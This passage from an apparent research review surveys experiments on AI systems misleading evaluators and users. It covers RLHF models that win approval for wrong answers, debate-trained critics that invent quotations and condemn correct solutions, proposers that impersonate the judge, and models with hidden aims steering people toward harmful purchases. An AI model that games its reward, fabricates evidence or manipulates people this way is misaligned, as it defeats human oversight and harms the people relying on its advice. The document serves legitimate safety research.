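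In both experiments, people often caught errors because the model contradicted itself. In the study by Si and colleagues, about 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgments on two-sided explanations were that both explanations supported the same answer. Recchia and colleagues studied 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined what they had learned from several lines of questioning, or did both. A more consistent model would give people fewer such clues, whether it was honestly mistaken or trying to deceive.

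Access to sources seems more promising than a second explanation, although the evidence is mixed. Si and colleagues found that when the explanation was wrong, adding the Wikipedia paragraphs raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw only the paragraphs scored 54%. The sources also have to contain the answer. The search system found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people who had the paragraphs did worse on the rest. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants could search the whole web, but only after reading GPT-4's answer. Reading the sources before the verdict might work better, but neither experiment randomly assigned people to do so.

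Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. All participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues did this, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. Because no group skipped this step, the results can't show whether it helped. A first answer on an unfamiliar subject may also be not much more than a guess, which gives people little reason to defend it.

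Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier test of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted less wrong advice but also less right advice, so there was no clear overall gain. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that wants satisfied users might be reluctant to adopt cognitive forcing.

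Showing people how uncertain an AI is about each answer can help them decide which answers to check. The general warning from Recchia and colleagues could not do this because it applied equally to every answer. Bansal and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence in each recommendation, and these people did better than either people or the AI alone. The researchers then tried *adaptive explanations*, which gave reasons for only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for the alternative as well when its confidence was low. These explanations did not significantly improve performance further.

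Confidence ratings are useful only if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. An honest system can fail this test by being confidently mistaken, and a manipulative one could discourage people from checking certain answers by reporting high confidence in them.

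## Whether training teaches models to mislead their evaluators

Most of the misleading advisers described so far had instructions to mislead. Those experiments show how well a model can deceive on request, but not whether it will learn to deceive when developers who want correct answers reward it for answers that look correct.

The general problem is *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Wen and colleagues mention a program that learned to play a boat game by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. Anyone watching could see that something had gone wrong. But when the score is a person's approval, a system can raise it by fooling the person who would have to notice the problem.

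Wen and colleagues call this *unintended sophistry*. They contrast it with earlier experiments in which researchers prompted models to deceive, trained them on malicious examples, or gave them rewards designed to be exploited.

### Three rewards

Their argument depends on keeping three rewards apart:

- The *oracle reward* is for being correct, according to readers without a time limit or a full set of software tests.
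- The *human reward* is the approval of a person in a hurry.
- The *training reward* is an automatic stand-in for that approval, and the only one of the three that the model is trained to increase.

If the stand-in has learned human biases, such as favoring confident or lengthy answers, training may raise human approval without improving correctness. But the model might instead exploit quirks of the stand-in that people don't share, and people would then reject its answers. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a test with people.

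For the QuALITY reading questions, Wen and colleagues used two stand-ins. The *task-specific* one imitated verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from people judging arguments about the stories. The *general* one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In a pilot study for the programming task, people checked a program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the programming stand-in rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts did (0.63).

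The human judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 programmers studying computer science or electronic engineering. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after RLHF.

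| Before → after RLHF | Reading, task-specific stand-in | Reading, general stand-in | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgments overall | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. After training with the task-specific stand-in, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

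Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific stand-in, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later version and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so judges had to rely more on their tests.

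### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) agree that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they question whether the experiment by Wen and colleagues used ordinary RLHF. Micah Carroll, who advised the project, was also the lead author of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The three had planned to build on the experiment, but while rerunning it they noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

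This may be because the stand-ins were not given the story during training. In the published code, they received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened version.

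A model that has seen only a tenth of a passage can't learn to answer most questions about it correctly, so it can only learn to argue well for a guess. This may also explain some of the fabricated evidence, since the model has little to quote.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed problems in the reading experiment that used the general stand-in. They replaced Llama 2, which could handle at most 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also gave the full story to both the model and the stand-in, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

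As a check, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but removed the story from the stand-in and shortened it for the model again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the training reward rose, so there was no reward hacking as Chandna and colleagues define it. Either the newer model or the reasoning step was therefore enough to remove reward hacking, though they did not test the two changes separately. Their claim that it was "entirely due" to the missing information goes beyond their results.

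That definition is also stricter than the one that matters for manipulation. In the check, the training reward apparently still rose while accuracy stayed near chance. Wen and colleagues expected much the same pattern from misleading models, with approval rising while correctness did not improve. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the arguments from this run would have misled people.

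According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the stand-ins' flaws were intrinsic to the design, because people who evaluate AI often have limited information. Wen added that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions none of this, and that those earlier judges had other help, such as being able to see which quotations were genuine.

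The reply is more convincing about withholding the story from the stand-ins than about withholding it from the model. Real raters often approve a summary or a piece of research without reading the sources, so a stand-in without the story imitates them reasonably well. But developers who want correct answers have no reason to hide the source from the model they are training.

The re-examination repaired only one of the three experiments, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. Chandna and colleagues argue from the code that the same faults apply to the task-specific stand-in. In the programming experiment, an input limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the model's programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. The limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder to read even without any pressure to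 fool a judge. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment without these limits.

### What the human results still support

Despite the faults in training, the human judges accepted more wrong outputs from the later model than from the earlier one, even though they had the full passage or could run the program. The reading experiment shows that a model can learn arguments that satisfy an automatic judge with no access to the story and also mislead hurried people who have it. It doesn't show that standard RLHF produces such a model, or how often.

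Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward mattered as well as the missing text. If the inputs in those runs were shortened in the same way, the shortening alone can't explain why people were misled.

The faults also affect Wen and colleagues' warning that detectors tested on deliberately deceptive models may miss deception that arises by itself. Researchers had previously trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing flawed programs. It scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF. The gap between the two results could also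 arise because the sabotaged model was following a learned rule for when to write bad code, while the RLHF model often lacked any information that its program was wrong, so a probe had nothing to detect.

Chandna and colleagues say that training on feedback has also taught deployed systems to mislead, but that feedback came from users rather than paid raters. The two kinds of feedback may differ a good deal, since a paid rater's job is to find the right answer, whereas users may reward a reply because they enjoyed it.

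### Ratings given after the outcome

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it base their rating partly on how they expect things to turn out, and the adviser can influence that expectation. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has a certain feature, because the customer won't discover the truth until after giving the rating.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing evaluators the outcome before they give the rating that the model learns from. Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, so the researchers simulated them. They then had 200 people use shopping assistants trained on either immediate ratings or these hindsight ratings. The participants rated the assistant straight after the conversation and again after learning what they had bought. The researchers also measured *true utility*, or how well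 the purchase served the customer. Assistants trained on hindsight ratings did better on the later ratings and on true utility.

The same customer gives both ratings and knows more when giving the later one, so differences in taste between raters don't affect the comparison. The experiment shows that a high immediate rating is poor evidence of good advice when the adviser can shape the customer's expectations. But shopping suits this method unusually well, because the customer soon finds out whether the product has the promised feature. Someone who accepts a false claim about history or a flawed legal argument may never discover the mistake.

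### Training debaters against a weak judge

Debate is another possible defence against reward hacking. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models, but most of the experiments described earlier used models that had already been trained. An early attempt to train models through debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to report an improvement. Its debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

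Two research groups in 2026 instead let the model choose its own answer, so they could see whether training pushes it towards true answers. Both experiments used mathematics problems and the same three roles as Elasky and colleagues' experiment: proposer, critic and weaker judge. The proposer's reward rises with the judge's approval, and the critic's reward falls with it. The judge does not learn during training. The researchers use an answer key only to measure the results.

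Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Training with debate made the proposer more accurate than training with the judge alone, but less accurate than training with rewards from the answer key. In the longer version of the debate, however, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. The critic sometimes agreed at first that a solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

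So training produced better solutions, but also a critic that misled the judge. That may be acceptable to a developer who plans to use only the proposer, but an overseer who relied on the debate to decide which solutions to trust would wrongly reject many good ones. The evidence is preliminary because the published comparison uses a single random starting point for each set-up, and because Wells and colleagues put more work into the instructions for debate than those for the lone proposer.

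Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used stronger Google models and harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model takes the place of the human rater. They measured the judge's performance with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right from wrong. It is closely related to the truth advantage defined earlier:

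*M* = (*H* − *F*) × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))].

As before, *H* is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The share of all solutions that are right is *s*, and the share the judge accepts is *a*. If *M* falls while the reward rises, the model is getting approval that the judge should not give.

When the proposer faced the judge alone, its accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. The proposer learned to write comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete, and in nearly all of them by the time training was 60% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

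With a critic, the judge's performance and the proposer's accuracy both held up for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

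Part of that stability may come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the researchers made each update to the model a quarter as large, and only half of the training examples taught it to solve problems. After the same number of steps, the model in debate had therefore had less opportunity to learn both mathematics and tricks. Slower training wouldn't explain the higher peak, or why the proposer in debate did not develop the same impersonations.

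### Critics that learn to mislead

The critic's behaviour is clearer evidence that training can teach a model to mislead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told one version of the critic to act as an "honest broker", confirming correct solutions and criticizing only real flaws, and told another to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both versions behaved the same way. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped and quibbled about the wording of the problem. Training rewarded it more when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right, and this reward overrode the instruction to be honest.

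Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long ones. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply improved the judge's performance, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. But the proposer also used its reply to write in capital letters and accuse the critic.

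The same rewards could make a deceptive model more honest. In another test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, though it once revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training went on, it began solving the problems correctly instead, presumably because correct solutions won more often. A critic told to mislead the weaker judge, however, kept inventing errors because doing so still earned rewards.

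The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers used the answer key to reward it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could tell which solutions were right but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated many responses and kept the ones that did best with the judge, a substitute for training that takes less compute. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimizing the critic as well as the proposer made no clear difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, by contrast, debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. The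 methods may explain the difference, because selecting among a model's existing responses can't reveal a tactic that the model almost never uses, whereas training can gradually make it common.

### Mistakes that judges share

None of these training experiments used people as judges. People would probably not be fooled by a solution disguised as their own verdict, but they have other weaknesses. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgments, but a mistake that most people make in the same situation does not, and training rewards a debater each time it creates that situation.

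Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of such errors *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues describe them as arguing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with varied members might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested part of this idea with language models as jurors. Three-member juries that discussed a debate were 63% accurate when they combined different models and personas, compared with 50% when the jurors were alike. Among similar jurors, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Enlarging the juries to seven members made no clear difference.

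These juries judged debaters that had not trained against them. A debater trained against a varied jury could search for arguments that fool several kinds of juror at once, and the jury's variety would then help less if many such arguments exist.

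## Manipulative tactics and mistaken conclusions measured separately

In some of the training experiments, critics invented quotations and judges then rejected correct solutions. The unfair method and the wrong verdict occurred together there, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a parent who has been coughing for five weeks asks an assistant whether to see a doctor, and a doctor who knew the symptoms would say yes. There are four possible cases.

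| Means | Conclusion | What the assistant does | Comparison with the doctor's verdict | Count of manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Right: the parent goes | Explains what can cause a long cough and how doctors test for it | No error | None |
| Fair | Wrong: the parent waits | Relies in good faith on outdated guidance that a cough can wait eight weeks | Error | None |
| Unfair | Right: the parent goes | Says that only a selfish parent would put it off | No error | Guilt |
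| Unfair | Wrong: the parent waits | Says that doctors invent illnesses to make money | Error | Distrust of others |

Comparison with the doctor's verdict detects the honest mistake but not the appeal to guilt, while counting cues detects only the appeal to guilt. Both measurements are needed to tell the four cases apart. The remedies also differ, since outdated guidance can be fixed with better information, but an assistant that appeals to guilt has to change how it argues.

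### Counting cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured tactics and effects separately in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, and assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering*: the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
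- *Non-explicit steering*: the model had a covert goal but no instructions to use cues, and it was not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- *Control*: participants read information cards and did not talk to a model.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception.

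They also measured four effects. Participants who began on the opposite side from the model or cards could *switch sides* by crossing the midpoint of the 0–100 scale. The others could *strengthen* their view by moving at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants then chose whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and whether to give up or risk bonus money by donating it to a campaign group, investing it or exchanging it for a trial of a food supplement. They learned only afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

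The percentages below come from the published counts, with the three countries combined.

| Subject and effect | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
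| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: sought advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: sought advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet none of the four policy effects clearly differed between the two conditions. This is the main evidence that using cues more often does not reliably make a model more persuasive.

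Two things weaken this evidence. First, the share of people who switched sides on policy differed by only 3 or 4 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −3 to +10, so a modest benefit from cues is still possible. Second, the non-explicit group also saw some cues. If each response had an independent 8.8% chance of containing one, about 37% of five-response conversations would include at least one.

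Explicit steering did have a larger effect than non-explicit steering on three of the other measures: strengthened views in finance, and both belief measures in health. But the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations, because they had checked their counting method only on policy. The larger effects may have come from the extra cues, from permission to deceive, or both. Only the non-explicit instructions prohibited deception.

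Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues were associated with particular effects. People were less likely to move towards the model's position, or to act on it, in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. The researchers did not correct these exploratory results for the number of comparisons. A model may also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, so an experimenter would have to assign cues at random to find out whether they cause the effects.

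### What the control cards hide

How persuasive the model appears on each topic depends heavily on how persuasive the cards were. Akbulut and colleagues report effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't, and the ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds among people who read cards. For switching sides under explicit steering, the ratio was 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. The ratio was lower for health than for policy, even though more people switched sides on health (55% compared with 49%), because the health cards were so effective. They presented their claims as reviews from focus groups, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards.

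Besides the cards, health differed from finance and policy in how people rated the model's knowledge. On a five-point scale, the ratings were 2.78 to 3.32 in health and above 4 in the other two. Under non-explicit steering, the model strengthened people's views on health less often than the cards did.

The cards also favoured one side, so the results measure how much more a conversation persuades people than slanted text does. They do not measure how far either one moves people from a better-informed view. The policy results have the same limit as the political persuasion experiments described earlier, because there was no reference verdict on questions such as whether Britain should invest in high-speed rail or local transport.

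Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but made commitments more often. This doesn't necessarily mean the AI influenced them more, because the researchers combined the conditions for these tests, apparently including the cards, and a general willingness to sign petitions or donate would produce the same pattern. The policies, funds and sums of money also differed in India. Still, a rate found in one country may not hold in another.

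### Scoring movement towards harmful options

An experiment can measure mistaken conclusions more directly if it defines a correct choice beforehand. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three scenarios each, about either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had four options, and the researchers designed one to be best and three to be harmful. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees.

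Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The model followed one of three sets of instructions. In the first, it was a neutral assistant that tried to benefit the user. In the second, it was a manipulative assistant that earned 100 points for steering the user to a specific harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. In the third, it had the same hidden aim and a list of eleven manipulative tactics.

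| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shift to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: ended with the best option | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: shift to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: ended with the best option | 66% | 37% | 40% |

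The figures for ending with the best option count both the people who shifted to it and those who had chosen it all along. The abstract gives somewhat different rates of harmful shifts for purchases, but the figures above match the detailed results.

The hidden aim lowered the share of people who chose the best purchase by about 33 percentage points. This drop measures error much more closely than a change in political opinion would. But Sabour and colleagues also counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, even though people who made that move had started no closer to the right answer, so the share who ended with the best option is easier to interpret.

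Users of the neutral assistant made harmful shifts in 28.3% of purchases, even though the assistant had instructions to help them. Some of these shifts may have been honest errors like those in the first table.

Giving the manipulative model a list of tactics had no clear effect on people's choices. This is limited evidence that tactics don't matter, because the model might have used much the same ones without the list. Sabour and colleagues report its tactics only for the condition in which it had the list. The experiment does show that a model with a hidden aim doesn't need to be told how to manipulate people.

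The right answers are also less certain for emotional problems than for purchases. Anyone can check that a product exceeds a stated budget. For a conflict with a friend, the study treated "active coping", which includes taking specific steps and seeking support from others, as the best response because earlier research had linked it to less anxiety and depression. But this could be the wrong advice for someone with good reason to end the friendship.

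### Who decides what counts as a tactic

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative cues, since people could not easily read every conversation. On clear examples labelled by experts, the model was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the model had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time.

The experts also reviewed a few of the hard cases. Their agreement with the model was 0.15 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Their agreement with laypeople was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues see this as a sign that the model captured the cues more consistently than laypeople did. They may be right, but 0.15 is still close to chance. In simulated conversations where the target model only had to help someone decide, 1.9% of its responses were flagged, so false alarms on ordinary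 advice are probably rare, but someone arguing for one side is more likely to write borderline sentences, such as a forceful description of a real danger.

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, a model and a researcher agreed 94.7% of the time on whether a conversation was sycophantic, meaning that the AI told the user what the user wanted to hear. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

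κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if the two had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa was 0.64, which implies that *e* was about 85%. One label was much more common than the other, so the two could agree most of the time just by choosing it.

A model may disagree with people because people disagree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how AI systems respond when a user disputes a claim. In classifying how each dispute came out, a model and an expert agreed with a kappa of 0.52, and two experts with a kappa of 0.54. A better model would hardly help, because the categories themselves are hard to apply. More specific questions seem to produce better agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the question was whether a response broke one particular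 rule, kappa was 0.71 between a model and people and 0.76 between people.

Rating how manipulative a whole conversation is seems harder. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters gave the same score on a five-point scale to only 6 of 17 conversations (35.3%), although their alpha of 0.61 suggests that many of the differences were small. *CogManip* (2026) compares a model's scores with people's on 1,680 dialogues. Some people used a range from 0 to 120, while most of the model's scores fell between 20 and 40. After adjustment for these differences in how they used the scale, the correlation was 0.459, so either set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. This level of agreement may be enough to compare average scores for two large groups of conversations, but not to decide whether a particular conversation was manipulative.

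Expertise may also affect how people label tactics. For tactics in the negotiation game Diplomacy, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports substantial agreement among experts, moderate agreement between experts and models, and markedly less between experts and crowd workers. Apologies and compliments were among the easiest tactics to identify, probably because their wording is distinctive.

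Raters often can't identify a manipulative tactic from the wording alone. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or invents a new one. If the assistant tells the coughing parent that the illness could be fatal, a rater needs to know some medicine to say whether that is an exaggeration. Counting cues therefore still requires some better-informed judgment, though on several smaller questions about particular statements instead of one about the whole decision.

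The number of manipulative tactics found also depends on which tactics are listed. When Sabour and colleagues gave the model their list, more than 80% of its responses used charm, pleasant associations, distraction or favourable reinterpretation of drawbacks. None of these is among the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. Inventing evidence isn't either, so the fabricated figures about open-access journals described at the beginning probably wouldn't have been counted. But much of the longer list describes ordinary salesmanship, such as asking someone to imagine enjoying a product, which isn't unfair if the product suits them.

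### Judging the means or the result

There are good reasons to judge the tactics themselves. The parent who sees a doctor out of guilt has still been treated badly, and may trust their own judgment less next time. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that developers can observe a model's behaviour before releasing it, while its effects on the public appear only later. Counting cues also works on political questions that have no agreed reference verdict.

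A model can avoid every listed tactic and still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present. Penalizing the listed tactics may only teach the model to use others, for the reason Soares and colleagues gave. A test that counts every mention of danger as an appeal to fear would also discourage honest warnings.

Judging manipulation by its result avoids relying on a list of tactics and gives more weight to the tactics that work. It is also closer to European Union law. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But the result depends on the listener as well as the speaker. A clumsy lie told to an expert does no damage, but the same system might tell it to someone who believes it.

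For a developer deciding whether to release a model, users' mistaken conclusions seem to be more important evidence than the model's manipulative cues, at least on questions with a dependable answer. Frequent cues are still a reason to investigate, even if the tested users resisted them. Cues matter more on questions of value, where researchers may have no better measure.

### What a combined test would need

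A combined test would vary the means of persuasion and the correctness of the answer independently. Experimenters would randomly assign an adviser to argue for the right or wrong answer, using either plain arguments or the same arguments with cues added. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Adviser's answer | Plain arguments | With manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong | 40% | 60% |

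The cues cause 20 more mistakes per 100 people when the adviser is wrong. When the adviser is right, the cues lead 8 more people per 100 to the right answer, which looks like a benefit if only accuracy counts. In the signal detection terms used earlier, sensitivity falls slightly, from 1.10 to 0.92, while bias moves from −0.29 to −0.71. This means that the cues here mainly make people more willing to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

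Such a test would need a reference verdict and a group that answers without an adviser. Raters who label the cues should not know which answer was right or what the participant decided, except where they need facts to judge a particular claim. Keeping the arguments the same is harder in a live conversation, where a model adapts to each reply. Written messages are easier to control but lack much of what makes a conversation persuasive.

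The test could also check whether people still accept the advice after learning how the adviser tried to influence them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that shows users a model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Among 488 people who sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective, those who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those who did not. Disclosure could also help assess the decision of the parent who went to the doctor out of guilt. If the parent would still go after recognizing the tactic, they also had other reasons to go.

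But people may also reject good advice once an interface labels its source manipulative. Everyone in that experiment talked to a manipulative model, so the results can't show how much of the change came from discernment and how much from general distrust. To separate the two, experimenters would have to attach similar warnings to an honest adviser and see whether people still accepted its good advice.

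## When the better-informed judges are mistaken, deceived or divided

This method counts a person's conclusion as mistaken when it differs from the verdict of better-informed judges, but those judges can also be wrong. They may make random mistakes, or an AI may mislead them as well as the person. On some questions they disagree so much that there is no single verdict to compare with.

### Random mistakes in the reference verdict

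Suppose a share *e* of two-way reference verdicts is wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the judges' own. If the judges' true accuracy is *a*, the experimenter will measure

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The first term covers questions on which the judge and the reference verdict are both right. The second covers questions on which both are wrong, so the experimenter counts the judge's answer as correct. If *e* is 10%, adviser A's judges in the earlier invented example, who are 71% accurate, would appear to be 66.8% accurate, and adviser B's judges, who are 62.5% accurate, would appear to be 60% accurate.

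The difference between the advisers shrinks from 8.5 points to 6.8. Random mistakes shrink every difference in accuracy by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so they make an AI's influence look weaker but don't change which of two systems looks worse. They can also raise other measures. Adviser A's false acceptance rate, for example, would rise from 46% to 50.2%, because some of the answers counted as wrong are really right, and A's judges accept most right answers.

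An experimenter who knows *e* can correct the measured accuracy by subtracting *e* and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*. But *e* is usually uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, a measured accuracy of 66.8% could mean a true accuracy of 69% to 74%.

Researchers can estimate *e* by having a second group answer the same questions. On the hard QuALITY questions, two sets of careful readers disagreed 10.9% of the time. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each set was wrong on about 6% of the questions. But this estimate leaves out any mistakes that both sets made.

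Answer keys written by experts can contain many more errors than a first check suggests. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped develop. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the test, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the resulting update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

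The 42% figure covers both wrong answers and faulty questions, and a faulty question can still have the right answer in the key, so the share of wrong answers may be lower. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one of the published sample problems contained a nonsensical formula that apparently nobody had reported, but the problem's author thought that models had basically understood the intended meaning anyway. The 1-in-20 figure comes from an earlier version of the collection, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42%.

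Errors in the key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose that on two-option questions an AI is right 98% of the time and the key 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The AI and the key will disagree on 11.6% of the questions, and the AI will be right in 84% of those disagreements. If the AI persuades people on these questions, an experimenter who trusts the key will record this as manipulation, even though most of it is good advice.

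### Mistakes that informed judges share

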